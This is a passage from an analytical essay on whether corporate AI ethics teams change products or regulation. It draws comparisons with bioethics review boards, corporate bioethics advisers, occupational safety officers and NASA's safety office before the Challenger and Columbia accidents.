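Decoupling, a gap between a company's stated policy and its practice, does not by itself prove deceit, since overworked reviewers or a badly designed review can also cause it. A critic would also need evidence that executives knew about the gap and told outsiders something else.

Most of the public evidence is weaker than that. Green, who introduced the same special issue, noted that Alphabet and Microsoft had told investors that products seen as unethical could damage their reputations and finances. That risk gives a company a motive to look ethical, but also a motive to fix its products. An outside researcher who had worked with Twitter on online harassment had the impression that the company cared more about deflecting criticism than about solving the problem. Google told researchers writing about sensitive topics to "take great care to strike a positive tone"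 about its products. This instruction is stronger evidence because it shows a company controlling what its own experts could tell the public, but it doesn't show why the company hired them.

One useful test would be whether a company gives its ethics staff costly powers that it doesn't advertise, such as letting a fairness team delay launches. A company that does this probably wants the team's judgement, because a power that nobody outside knows about brings no publicity.

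Sincere executives can still run a useless department or build a harmful product. The technologist Berjon says that people who meant well have caused most of the misery in human history. So evidence of good intentions does not show whether ethics staff have any effect.

### Counting what a team changed

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. They asked separately whether new ethics practices had taken hold and whether products had changed, and found "significant decoupling" between the two. Interviews can reveal such a gap, but measuring it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the ethics team.

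In a hypothetical company, an ethics team reviews 100 launches and asks for changes to 40 of them. Product teams make the changes in 30 cases, so the company could truthfully announce that they accept 75% of the ethics team's requests. But in 25 of those cases the change would have happened anyway, for example because a lawyer had already asked for it or an engineer had already scheduled it. The ethics team therefore affected only 5 launches.

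Day's reading group compared corporate ethics to carbon credits, which let a company pay for virtue instead of practising it. The effects of the two should also be counted in the same way. Paying to protect a forest cuts emissions only if someone would otherwise have cut the forest down. Similarly, an ethics request has an effect on a product only if the product team would not have made the change anyway.

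In practice, nobody knows how many launches would have changed without a review. A company could estimate this by introducing reviews in some divisions before others. If the same sorts of changes were made to 30 of 100 launches with a review and 25 of 100 similar launches without one, the difference would suggest that reviews led to changes in 5 of every 100 launches.

A difference that small could easily be chance. By the usual statistical standards, the company would need roughly 1,250 launches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few companies release that many comparable products, so a team with a small but real effect may never be able to prove it. An easier method is to have product teams write down their plans before the review and compare those plans with what they release. This would identify the repair the engineer had already scheduled, but not one that somebody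 would have thought of later without the review.

Changes also differ in importance. Changes to five launches might mean five new warning labels, or they might include the withdrawal of a system that would have wrongly rejected thousands of job applicants. Even a large change to a product may not make its users better off, and finding out whether it did requires measuring errors or harm after the release.

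### Teams that never block anything

An evaluator can also underestimate a team's influence. In a second invented example, product managers drop 12 risky plans at the drafting stage because they expect the company's ethics team to object. The team then approves all 100 launches it reviews without asking for anything. Its approval record suggests it had no effect, even though it stopped 12 products.

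In the 1930s, the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this kind of power the rule of anticipated reactions, meaning that people adjust their actions to the response they expect from others. As a result, the most powerful team and the weakest one look alike in company records, since neither ever blocks a launch.

Several kinds of evidence could help distinguish an ethics team that influences decisions from one that exists for show. Abandoned drafts and old messages may show why managers gave up a plan. If the company closes the team and similar plans soon reappear, the team was probably preventing them. An auditor could also submit a fictitious plan with a serious fault in it, much as inspectors test airport security by trying to carry a fake weapon through. If the team approves the plan, it isn't doing its job. If it objects, the auditor can see whether anyone acts on the objection.

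A fall in the number of risky plans that reach the team is more ambiguous. Managers may have dropped the plans, or they may have avoided review by calling a new product a minor update. Avoiding review would be a gap between policy and practice, and the plans would later appear in products on sale.

### The survey of auditors

In one survey, 80% of AI auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented, according to *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. This is one of the few numbers in the debate. The survey comes from *Who Audits the Auditors?*, for which Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022) identified 438 people who audited AI systems or did closely related work. They received 152 anonymous survey answers and interviewed 10 industry leaders.

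The figure shows that companies commonly reject at least some of what auditors recommend, not that they rejected 80% of the recommendations. An auditor who had one recommendation rejected in ten years counts the same as an auditor whose every recommendation was rejected. If companies accepted nine out of ten recommendations, an auditor who had made 15 would still have about a 79% chance of having seen at least one rejected. The survey result is therefore compatible with auditors having a great deal of influence or almost none.

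It also leaves out how serious the rejected recommendations were and whether companies would have made the accepted changes anyway. Only about a third of the people identified responded, and those with a grievance may have been more willing to reply. Some auditors work for outside firms, so the result may not hold for a company's own ethics staff.

In an interview with Marketplace, *Algorithms can be biased. Could auditors lend a hand?*, Costanza-Chock said it was "extremely difficult to tell" whether audits were having their intended effect, because companies disclosed so little. Only half of the auditors checked whether people harmed by a system could report the harm to the company. Without such reports, an auditor may be unable to tell whether a recommendation helped anyone.

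### Does the presence of ethics staff weaken regulation?

Mittelstadt wrote that when companies commit themselves to ethical principles, they give policymakers a reason not to regulate. That is plausible, but it doesn't prove that policymakers acted on that reason. To show that ethics staff weakened a law, a critic would need evidence that lobbyists cited the staff as an argument against the law and that lawmakers accepted the argument.

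The EU's expert group on AI is close to a test case. Green recounts that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of four ethicists among its 52 members, was assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that the group would rule out. Industry representatives had them removed, and Metzinger concluded that the industry was using ethics debates as decoration for its investment strategy. But the EU later passed the AI Act, which came into force in 2024 and bans some uses of AI. The ethics guidelines may have delayed or softened the law, but they did not prevent it.

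Ethics work may also change what lawmakers pay attention to. Bietti argued that Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts who rule on disputed posts, protected the company from other kinds of scrutiny by drawing attention to individual posts and away from the algorithm that decides what people see. A critic could check this by counting how often hearings and bills deal with each subject before and after a company sets up such a board.

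Some evidence goes against the charge of ethics washing. Bietti noted that the ethics board of Axon, an American company that makes police equipment, had recognised the importance of public oversight of facial recognition. Ahlawat and colleagues pointed out that rules that rely on companies to check their own compliance need people inside who can do the checking. They also found that ethics staff used the prospect of regulation to get products changed, which gives these staff a practical reason to want regulation.

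If a company's ethics team reduces harm, lawmakers are right to see regulation as less urgent. But a law would stay in force even if the company closed the team, which it can do at any time. A company may oppose a law requiring reviews it claims to do already just because it dislikes the paperwork, but it should have to explain what else it would lose.

### What would count for and against the charge

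Wagner proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethics initiative seriously:

1. People with a stake in the technology take part early and regularly.
2. Someone independent and external oversees the work.
3. The organisation explains how and why it made its decisions.
4. It keeps to a stable list of standards and can justify choosing them.
5. Ethics does not replace fundamental rights.
6. The organisation says how its commitments relate to the law, and what happens when the two conflict.

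These six criteria would expose many empty initiatives. But they mostly concern procedure, and a company could meet all six and still release the same products, so a fuller test also has to cover results.

Critics and companies should agree on the tests before they see the evidence. Otherwise, a critic can dismiss every change a company accepts as too small a sacrifice to matter and treat every change it refuses as proof of ethics washing. A company can claim that its ethics team never blocks anything because product managers already act responsibly.

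| Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies hire the staff to deceive | Executives know that reviews have no bearing on launches and tell the public that they do | The company gives staff costly powers it does not advertise, or publishes findings that hurt sales |
| The staff have no effect, because teams ignore the policy | Products go out without the required review, or managers relabel them to avoid it | Reviews take place early enough to alter the product, including for the most profitable launches |
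| The staff have no effect, because the policy does not work | Reviewed products change no more than similar unreviewed ones, and reviewers approve a planted fault | Managers drop risky plans because they expect an objection, those plans return if the team closes, and users suffer less harm |
| Safety work is safetywashing in the technical sense | Safety scores rise only as fast as general ability | Newer models do less harm than older ones of equal ability |
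| The staff weaken regulation | Lobbyists cite the team against a bill, and lawmakers repeat the argument when they reject or soften it | Staff give regulators evidence they could not get elsewhere, or the company supports a law that would make its reviews compulsory |

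## What happened when bioethics became a profession?

Bioethics, the study of moral problems in medicine and biology, became a paid occupation in the United States in the 1970s. Its practitioners now have university degrees, a professional association, a code of ethics and a certificate. Many of them work inside the hospitals, universities and companies whose conduct they examine, so their history is a good test of whether ethicists gain power over the people they advise. Boards that review research on human beings can legally stop a study, but ethicists who advise hospitals and companies can rarely stop anything. Half a century of growing professional standing has done little to change that.

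### Review boards that can stop a study

In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher described 22 unethical medical experiments. In 1972 the Associated Press reported on the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had followed hundreds of Black men since 1932, some of them with syphilis, to record the course of the disease. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but nobody offered it to the men with syphilis until the article appeared, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act. Any organisation that applied for a federal health grant to study human subjects then had to set up an institutional review board, a committee that examines the risks to those subjects.

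Committee review of research began before the Tuskegee scandal. Homedes and Ugalde (2025), in *Are we expecting too much from existing research ethics committees?*, trace it to 1953, when the National Institutes of Health began requiring a panel's approval for clinical research in its own facilities. The National Research Act later turned this funding agency's policy into law.

The current rule for trials of drugs and medical devices, *IRB Functions and Operations* in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets a review board approve a study, demand changes or reject it, and suspend one that causes unexpected serious harm. Hospital or university officials can reject a study the board has approved, but they cannot approve one it has not, even if the trial would be lucrative. On the five-step scale this is a sign-off right, and it is stronger than a company's internal rule because the institution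 cannot withdraw it. However, these provisions do not protect board members' jobs.

A board can stop a study without having a bioethicist among its members, so bioethicists as a profession do not hold this power. The rule requires at least one member whose main concerns lie outside science to be at the meeting, and that person could as easily be a lawyer or a minister.

The rule also limits what a board may consider. Its members weigh the risks to people in the study, but should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. They could reject a gene-editing trial because its consent form misleads patients, but shouldn't reject it because the technique might one day let parents choose their children's traits.

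A review board's legal power does not guarantee a careful review. In an undercover GAO test reported in 2009, one of three independent boards approved a plan for testing a fictitious medical device. Independent boards have no ties to the institutions that run or sponsor research. Their share of reviews of investigational drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, and private equity investors have helped merge them into fewer, larger firms. Some policymakers worry that these boards have a financial reason to review as many studies as possible. Federal inspectors visit few of the country's roughly 2,300 boards each year, and GAO found that the two agencies responsible had never assessed how well the reviews protect research participants.

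### Outsiders in medical decisions

In *The History of Bioethics*, Stevens (2014) draws on the historian David Rothman to describe how outsiders entered medicine. Rothman wrote that doctors still had a monopoly over medical ethics in 1966, but that less than a decade later, laypeople dominated a national commission that was setting the standards.

One of Rothman's cases began in 1969 at Johns Hopkins Hospital. The parents of a baby with Down syndrome refused permission for an operation to clear a blocked intestine, and the baby starved to death over 15 days. Some staff were so disturbed that they took the matter outside the hospital. A film about the case brought bad publicity, and the directors announced a review board from several disciplines to advise on difficult cases.

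Some doctors were glad of the help, but they still decided whether to ask for it. Two legal changes in 1973 weakened the doctors' position. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Roe v. Wade*, which legalised abortion, strengthened the case for letting parents decide, and a new law against disability discrimination gave the newborns a claim of their own. Rothman concluded that doctors had lost their sole control over such decisions. Ethicists benefited from that change, but their own standing contributed only a little to it.

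Rothman also thought the newcomers asked too few questions. Philosophers became more prominent in the field than social scientists, and they concentrated on individual rights. They did not ask why most babies in intensive care came from poor families, or whether the money spent on their care would do more good elsewhere.

### A short list of principles

The sociologist John Evans offered an explanation for this narrowing. In 1974 Congress told a new commission to identify the principles that should govern experiments on humans. The commission's Belmont Report named three, each with a matching procedure. Respect for persons required informed consent, beneficence required an assessment of risks and benefits, and justice required a fair choice of subjects. An official could check all three without studying philosophy or settling a religious dispute. Evans wrote that such principles offered the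 "lure of calculability and predictability" (quoted in Brian, 2012, *Assessing Corporate Bioethics*).

Evans studied how this affected the debate over human genetic engineering between the 1950s and the mid-1990s. Theologians had asked whether people should alter human genes at all. Scientists who did not want Congress to answer that question called for government advisory committees instead. Religious and political groups could still use their own arguments among themselves, but in public they had to use the shared language of principles. Evans argued that it became impossible, in that language, to choose to do no genetic engineering. People could use the principles to require a patient's consent to a genetic change, but not to judge whether the change was desirable.

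The need for funding pushed the field in the same direction. The Hastings Center, founded in 1969 as the first bioethics institute, wanted to be independent and started with a loan from a founder's mother. By 1971 a federal official was warning its staff that administrators wanted problems solved as well as analysed. In 1975 the National Institutes of Health refused to renew a grant for work on genetics, partly because the application seemed "antitechnological" and partly because the center had not produced guidelines for screening agencies. The center came to write guidelines for technologies it assumed would go ahead. It published advice on mass genetic screening, but declined to join a lawsuit by Black groups against compulsory sickle-cell tests for schoolchildren.

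In Abbott's terms, bioethicists won jurisdiction over how to do controversial research and largely gave up their claim to say whether anyone should do it. That may have been a good bargain. Albert Jonsen, one of the field's founders, thought the national commissions had radically changed American research. A rule on informed consent also protects people who would gain nothing from an unresolved argument about human nature. But the bargain also suited the scientists, who kept control of their goals.

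### Hospital consultants

Hospital ethicists deal with disputes over the care of individual patients. If a family wants to keep a dying man on a ventilator and his doctors want to stop, an ethics consultant may hear both sides, explain the options and recommend one. In 1998 the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, the field's main professional association, defined this work as a service to help people address uncertainty or conflict about values.

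Ethics consultants have remained advisers. Klugman points out in *Certifying Clinical Ethics* that they make recommendations, have no patients of their own and see only the cases they are invited to. Hospitals cannot bill for the service, so it looks like a cost. In an earlier essay, *Is Bioethics A Profession?*, Klugman applied Abbott's theory and concluded that ethicists have no territory because they always work as guests in somebody else's institution.

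Many hospitals have ethics services but seldom use them. *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation* reports that 93% of American hospitals had an ethics committee that gave consultations by the end of the 1990s. But a later survey of 600 hospitals found a median of three consultations a year. So for most decisions, ethicists are at the lowest level of the scale, where people may consult them but don't have to.

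Clinical ethics committees may still have influence when someone does consult them. A systematic review, *Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees*, found that the committees seemed to do good and that many studies reported satisfied users. But the studies disagreed about what counted as success, and a satisfied doctor may have wanted support for a decision already made.

Even the newer forms of consultation follow this pattern. Stanford's bioethics centre developed a service for scientists with ethical questions that no review board covers, and described it as "advisory and collaborative rather than having decision-making authority". Evans called this a subordinate jurisdiction. In his view, bioethicists had fought to be outsiders who made scientists respect the public's values, but were now helping scientists decide for themselves.

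### What certification has changed

The association's 1998 report set out core competencies for consultants, and a code of ethics followed in 2014. Schwab objected that many of the duties in the code were too general to belong to any one occupation. He contrasted them with the American Medical Association's principles, some of which become absurd if you replace "physician" with "barista".

In 2018 the association backed a certificate called Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified, or HEC-C. Fox explains in *One Letter Apart* that candidates must pass a standardised examination and document practical experience. Klugman puts the experience requirement at 400 hours. The HEC-C thus requires some evidence that the candidate has done the job, unlike the AIGP in AI governance, a multiple-choice exam that anyone may sit.

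Few ethics consultants have earned the certificate. By June 2023, 779 people had earned it, while the United States had more than 27,000 ethics consultants, according to *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* (2023). That is about 3%. Fox counted 1,010 people in the certificate's public directory in August 2026, which would be about 4% if the number of consultants has stayed the same.

Klugman had predicted at the launch that a certificate would mean something only if employers required it and paid for it. *Update on National Certification for Individuals Who Perform Ethics Consults* reported that some have used it as a step on a career ladder or as a "desired minimum standard". But consultants generally need no licence, and each hospital decides how much the certificate counts. Another organisation now sells a credential called HCEC-C, which requires no initial practice hours and uses open-book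 course exams. Fox found only one holder in that organisation's directory, but there is no licensing board to tell a hospital or a patient which credential to trust.

A medical degree still seems to give ethics consultants more standing. *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for* (Wasserman, Brummett and Navin, 2023) reports a survey in which full-time consultants with a clinical doctorate said they earned about $188,000 on average, compared with about $146,000 for those with a non-clinical one. Pay varied widely within each group, and doctors can earn more elsewhere, so the gap is only indirect evidence of standing. Comparing how often doctors follow the advice of certified and uncertified consultants would provide better evidence.

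Some critics think certification is wrong in principle. The sociologist Charles Bosk opposed licensing or certifying ethics consultants. According to Klugman, Bosk saw no legitimate basis for the consultants' moral authority and thought they had been pushed into the role when patients began to face more decisions about their own care. The lawyer Giles Scofield argued from the 1990s on that claiming expertise in right and wrong is hard to reconcile with democracy, where citizens may disagree about morals as equals.

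Rasmussen (2006) suggests in *Bioethics Consultation for Pharmaceutical Corporations* that training can make someone an expert on the arguments about a case, the values behind each position and the consequences of each choice. It is much less clear whether training can make someone an expert on the correct answer, because no experiment can check it. An exam can test the first kind of expertise. That expertise supports a consultant's right to be heard, but it gives a doctor or a family no reason to accept the consultant's verdict over their own.

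### Ethics boards inside companies

Around 2000, bioethicists also began working for drug and biotechnology companies. Research on human embryonic stem cells, which destroys embryos, was especially controversial. Elias (2001) reported in *Absent federal oversight, stem cell companies police themselves* that three American companies were working on this research without federal oversight. All three had ethics boards and pointed to them as proof of good conduct. One was Geron, whose managers expected public controversy and wanted an outside evaluation of the research, according to *Geron Corporation and the Role of Ethics Advice* (Stanford Graduate School of Business).

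Another was Advanced Cell Technology, a small firm that had caused an outcry in 1998 by announcing a hybrid of human and cow cells. Brian, who conducted more than 40 interviews for a study of three company boards, gives the fullest account of it. Michael West, the chief executive, said he had wanted to give the board a veto over research, but his lawyers told him this would conflict with the company's duty to its shareholders. West instead gave the members what he called the "power of the pen". They could see everything the company was doing and criticise it in public, as long as they didn't reveal technical secrets.

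The board seems to have had real influence at first. West said the company delayed its research for 18 months while the members designed a consent process for women who donated eggs. The members also resisted a company lawyer who argued that federal rules on human subjects did not bind a private firm. These recollections come from people with a reason to defend the arrangement, but the two sides' accounts agree.

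The board's influence did not last. One member told Brian that the board usually saw a study only when the manuscript was about to go to a journal or was already in press. The board also met less often when money was short. Brian concluded that it became disconnected from the company's decisions after West left. The members' power to denounce experiments in writing was then of little use, because they could not use it against experiments they had not heard about.

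One member, the University of Pennsylvania bioethicist Glenn McGee, had already complained about this. He resigned in October 2000 after learning that the company was cloning endangered animals. *And now, ethics for sale?* (Boyce, 2001) quotes him as saying that he was "clearly being used". His former colleagues replied that he had never attended a meeting. West admitted to a Senate hearing that he had not discussed the animal cloning with every member and that this was wrong.

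By contrast, SmithKline Beecham, a large drug company, assembled a board of eminent scholars and told nobody outside the company, even when members suggested publicising it. This is good evidence against a publicity motive, and the company was probably sincere. But the board made no recommendations, had no say over research and disappeared after the company merged into GlaxoSmithKline. Executives thought the board had made them better informed, but admitted that they had no way to measure its effect. The company's research programme probably went on much as it would have without the board.

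### Elliott's criticism and the replies

Carl Elliott, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, was the best-known critic of these arrangements. In First Things' *The Best Bioethics That Money Can Buy*, he said, "Bioethics boards look like watchdogs, but they are used like show dogs." In a 2002 essay for the London Review of Books, he compared corporate bioethicists to regulators who come to serve the industry they regulate. These bioethicists depend on richer and more powerful people for money and prestige, he argued, so they have an interest in never offering more than a quiet word of caution. He thought disclosing the payments would only make them look normal.

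A company can get the advice it wants without corrupting anyone. Rasmussen describes how it can "cherry pick" by reading what bioethicists have published and approaching one who already agrees. If three of ten well-known bioethicists support a kind of research and the company appoints those three to an ethics board, they can all give their honest opinion and the board will be unanimous. An outsider who hears only of the unanimous approval won't know how the other seven would have voted.

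West once said of choosing an ethics panel that "it all depends on who you pick". Members of his board defended this to Brian by comparing the board to an animal research committee, which could not work if a member opposed all animal experiments. People who accept embryo research can still disagree about how many embryos to use. Governments choose their advisers in a similar way. Staff who helped set up President Clinton's bioethics commission told Brian they had deliberately picked mostly liberal members. Such a board can improve a project, but its approval is poor evidence that the project should exist.

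Confidentiality makes such boards harder to judge. Elliott's friends in corporate work told him that they had prevented unethical practices and would give examples if their contracts allowed it. He replied that he had never read an industry-funded ethics article that criticised the company paying for it.

The drug company Eli Lilly, for example, hired four consultants after the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 1996 that homeless men who drank heavily were taking part in its early drug trials. The consultants negotiated the right to publish their general views as long as they did not describe the company's own operations. They published an article arguing that nothing justified excluding homeless people from trials as a group, which critics cited as bought advice. They described what Lilly was doing wrong in a confidential 80-page report, so readers saw the conclusion that suited the company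 and none of the criticism. The consultants could not judge their own influence because Lilly never told them which recommendations it had adopted.

Lilly later set up a bioethics committee made up mostly of its own employees. One outside member said the committee could set company policy in some areas unless the chief executive rejected it. The committee's paper on stem cells became policy, but the chief medical officer doubted the paper had changed anyone's work, since most of the few people doing that research had helped to write it.

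The most prominent bioethicist working with industry was Arthur Caplan, who directed the University of Pennsylvania's bioethics centre. In *Pharma Buys a Conscience*, Elliott (2001) noted that Caplan had warned that yielding to economics "undercuts arguments for professionalism" while he consulted for drug and biotechnology firms and ran a centre partly funded by Pfizer, Monsanto and Geron. *First Things* described Caplan as believing that the risk was real but manageable. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Bioethic Inc*, other defenders said that bioethicists deserved payment like anyone else and could spot moral problems that a company would miss.

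Ronald Green, who chaired Advanced Cell Technology's board, took no payment and wrote in *Under advisement* that he served because stem cells might cure serious diseases. Other members declined payment or accepted $200 a day. This largely rebuts the charge that the company bought their opinions. Brian pointed out, though, that they were deeply committed to the research succeeding, and an adviser who wants a cure may find it as hard to say no as one who wants a fee.

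Rasmussen argued that a compromised adviser would seldom harm patients, because the Food and Drug Administration was the main protection against a dangerous drug. Such an adviser would more likely damage the profession's credibility. This argument is reasonable for drug trials, where regulators and review boards also examine the plans, but less reassuring for the early embryo research, where the companies' own boards were filling a gap left by the government.

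### Comparisons with AI ethicists

Cocchiaro and Morley compared AI ethicists to hospital ethics consultants. The first eight years of the Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C) credential suggest that a certificate has little effect until employers require it. The credential doesn't give consultants the independence that Cocchiaro and Morley also wanted, because the hospital still employs them.

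Mittelstadt's contrast between medicine and AI limits how far the comparison between bioethics and AI ethics goes. A hospital ethics consultant can appeal to the doctor's legal duty to the patient, but an equally qualified AI ethicist has no such duty to appeal to and so starts from a weaker position.

If West's account is accurate, Advanced Cell Technology's 18-month delay is a counterexample from bioethics to the claim in *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* that companies refuse any change that would slow development. But the delay depended on a chief executive who wanted the board's advice. His colleagues told him he was being silly, because no law required him to have an ethics committee.

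## What does the history of safety engineering show about advice without authority?

Companies have employed safety officers since the early 1900s, about a century longer than they have employed AI ethicists. Safety officers inspect workplaces, investigate accidents, write procedures and advise managers on preventing injuries. The occupation now has professional exams, associations and a basis in law, but safety officers still depend on managers to act on their advice. NASA's space shuttle program had a similar arrangement, which two official inquiries into fatal accidents examined in detail.

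### A legal basis for giving advice

Before the 1970s, British safety law consisted largely of detailed rules for particular hazards. A rule might require a guard on a certain machine, for example, and a manager could comply by buying one. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 put a general duty on employers to protect their workers as far as was reasonably practicable. Companies needed specialists to meet this duty, because somebody had to find the hazards, judge which were serious and choose remedies.

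Hale and Booth, who wrote a history of the British profession, said the Act gave safety staff a "legal hook on which to hang their advisory role". The quotation appears in Safety and Health Innovation Network's *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), a literature review from RMIT University. European law later went further when a 1989 directive required employers to use competent advice on safety (Walters, *Professions, power and paradox in occupational safety and health*, 2024).

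Employers do not have to follow the advice, though. On the five-step scale, this is a loose version of the requirement to consult, because an employer can have a competent adviser and still not ask about a particular machine. But the law makes ignoring the adviser riskier. If a manager rejects a written warning about a scaffold and the scaffold collapses, a prosecutor can use the warning against the company. A fairness engineer's warning creates a similar legal risk only if the unfairness is also illegal.

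The rules about who may do the job are much weaker. Australia's main safety association offers several levels of certification, all voluntary, and only a small share of its members have taken it up. Provan and Pryor, who studied the Australian profession, say this is because neither regulators nor employers require it. People often rise from safety coordinator to adviser to manager based on their previous job titles, whatever their education, so a certificate does little to help them advance. Hospital ethics consultants in the United States have shown similarly little interest in their own certification.

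Walters compared safety officers with company doctors, who are also employees. The law often entitles these doctors to independent professional judgement, but Walters found little to suggest that the law or professional bodies had given safety officers the same independence. A 1985 International Labour Organization convention calls for occupational health services that are professionally independent of both employers and workers, but only 35 countries have ratified it.

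### How safety officers persuade managers

Many safety officers are middle managers with little formal power. In a French survey, 44% said their companies excluded them from management committee meetings, and only 2.5% felt at ease negotiating with management. Researchers in Quebec found that managers regularly asked safety staff for technical advice but rarely consulted them before choosing machinery. A safely designed machine protects everyone who uses it, but after the purchase, a safety officer can often do little more than recommend gloves, training and warning signs.

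An Australian survey from 2005 found that safety staff spent considerably more time on protective equipment and procedures than on the design of work. More recent Danish research, from 2022, described something similar. Danish law requires safety coordinators on construction projects, but they seldom took part in decisions about planning and design, so a law can create the role without ensuring that coordinators are involved in those decisions.

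Madigan and colleagues asked Australian safety professionals how they influenced the managers above them. The professionals most often used rational persuasion, such as a business case or research evidence. If that failed, they commonly cited a regulation or company policy. In a later survey, managers rated rational persuasion the most effective tactic, and personal appeals and citing rules the least effective. Safety professionals agreed that citing rules worked badly, but they still did it often.

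These ratings, which make the 1974 Act's legal backing look nearly useless, may be misleading. People like to think that evidence persuades them, and few managers will say they gave in to a threat. The law may also be part of the business case, since a machine guard looks like better value to a manager who knows the fine for an injury. Comparing what managers did after each kind of appeal would be a better test.

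The ratings probably show that an officer who keeps citing the law will have more trouble with managers later. For *Benefactor or burden*, Provan, Dekker and Rae (2018) interviewed safety professionals at an energy company. According to the Safety and Health Innovation Network, these professionals could use legal obligations to push managers into accepting their ideas, but believed this damaged relationships they would need again. Respondents to the surveys by Madigan and colleagues also thought that command-and-control managers drove safety staff to apply pressure and cite rules. Safety staff may therefore use their least effective tactics on the managers who are hardest to persuade.

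Safety staff at a large French construction company used less obvious methods. They controlled the flow of information about accidents, used the company's purchasing power to change how subcontractors worked, and chose financial, legal or moral arguments to suit the listener. They also made friends in departments such as procurement, which got them into meetings they couldn't otherwise attend.

### Safety work and the safety of work

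A safety officer can be busy all year without making anyone safer. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) defines "safety work" as activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, and "the safety of work" as the prevention of injury. It argues that organisations substitute evidence of safety work for evidence that the work is safe, which is extremely hard to get.

Suppose a building site averages one serious injury every two years. It has about a 61% chance of getting through any one year without one. If a good safety officer halves the risk, the chance rises to about 78%. After one year without a serious injury, the site manager can't tell whether the officer made a difference, but can easily count the inspections and training sessions. This is how Bromley and Powell's gap between means and ends can persist for years without anyone behaving dishonestly.

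Rae and Provan's model divides safety work into four kinds, which have rough equivalents in AI companies.

| Kind of safety work | Purpose | On a building site | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | To remind colleagues that safety matters | Opening a meeting with a story about an accident | Giving a talk on responsible AI to new staff |
| Demonstrated | To show regulators, clients and other outsiders that the company is safe | Preparing for a client's audit | Publishing a report on a model's safety tests |
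| Administrative | To run the company's own safety procedures | Completing and filing risk assessments | Keeping the records of each launch review |
| Physical | To change the equipment or conditions that could hurt someone | Putting a rail around an open edge | Retraining a model that scores women too low |

Rae and Provan did not dismiss safety work that leaves the site as dangerous as before, because a company that cannot convince outsiders it is doing enough for safety may be unable to carry on its business. But this means a safety department or an AI ethics team can be worth its cost to the company without preventing a single injury.

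Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) used the model in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* to study what safety professionals do. They interviewed 12 mid-level and senior professionals every month for six months, and an embedded researcher observed safety professionals at work for more than 240 hours. The researchers then sorted the tasks into the four kinds.

The professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work. They had difficulty doing physical safety work within their organisations, and the researchers reported finding no work aimed at reducing risks to workers. The professionals often could not say what a task was meant to achieve. They made little use of safety research, and line managers' objectives took priority over the professionals' advice.

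The sample was only twelve people, and junior officers, who spend more time on site, might do more physical work. Administrative work can also prevent injuries indirectly, for example when a new procedure requires a crew to check a scaffold. Still, the researchers watched people at work over several months, so this is better evidence than a survey. The professionals also could not explain the purpose of some tasks, which is troubling because they could hardly have known whether those tasks were working. Provan, Dekker and Rae (2017) had already reviewed more than 100 publications on safety professionals in *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs* and found very little empirical research on what they do.

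### The missing safety staff at NASA

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. On that cold morning, the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed and let hot gas escape. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against the launch in a teleconference with NASA, but their managers overruled them.

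The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, heard many hours of testimony before realising that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. In a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program", the commission reported that nobody had thought to invite them to the pre-launch teleconference and that they had no representative on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

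One reason was that safety staff worked for the people they were supposed to check. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety groups reported to the supervisors responsible for preparing the shuttle for launch. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety overall and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

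Safety staff had also missed evidence in their own files. Inspectors found damage or gas leaks at the O-rings in these joints on only one of the first nine shuttle flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the 25th, which was Challenger's last. Marshall's quality director, Wiley Bunn, admitted that if his staff had assembled the figures properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you". In 1983 the safety director at the Johnson Space Center proposed the change that stopped many booster problem reports from reaching the shuttle's managers there. He later said he was trying to streamline the system. The right to stop the launch would have been little use to safety staff, because they had not noticed the danger.

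NASA had a formal way to stop a launch, called a launch constraint, for problems serious enough to justify not flying. After severe O-ring damage on a 1985 flight, the manager of the booster project at Marshall Space Flight Center placed a constraint on later flights, then waived it for one flight after another. The constraint failed because the manager responsible for the boosters also had the power to waive it.

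### The safety office after Challenger

The Rogers Commission recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, have "direct authority" for safety throughout the agency and be independent of its programmes. In July 1986 the administrator, James Fletcher, created a safety office at NASA headquarters. It soon began studying shuttle faults, overtime and shortages of spare parts.

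The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the next fatal accident, concluded that the office had never met the commission's intent. Its head lacked direct authority, and safety work across NASA still depended on other programmes for money. Congress's auditors had reported in 1990 that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization" because the safety offices at its field centres got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw, but NASA did not change this arrangement.

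In practice, the shuttle programme bought safety services from the field centres. When money was short, it could buy less checking, and a safety manager who annoyed the programme's managers could lose the budget for safety staff. Even without a threat, the safety manager would know that next year's budget depended on the programme.

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the heat shield on the left wing. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing and managers refused. Managers would change their minds only if the engineers proved that the wing was dangerous, and the engineers had to do that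 without the pictures that could have shown the damage.

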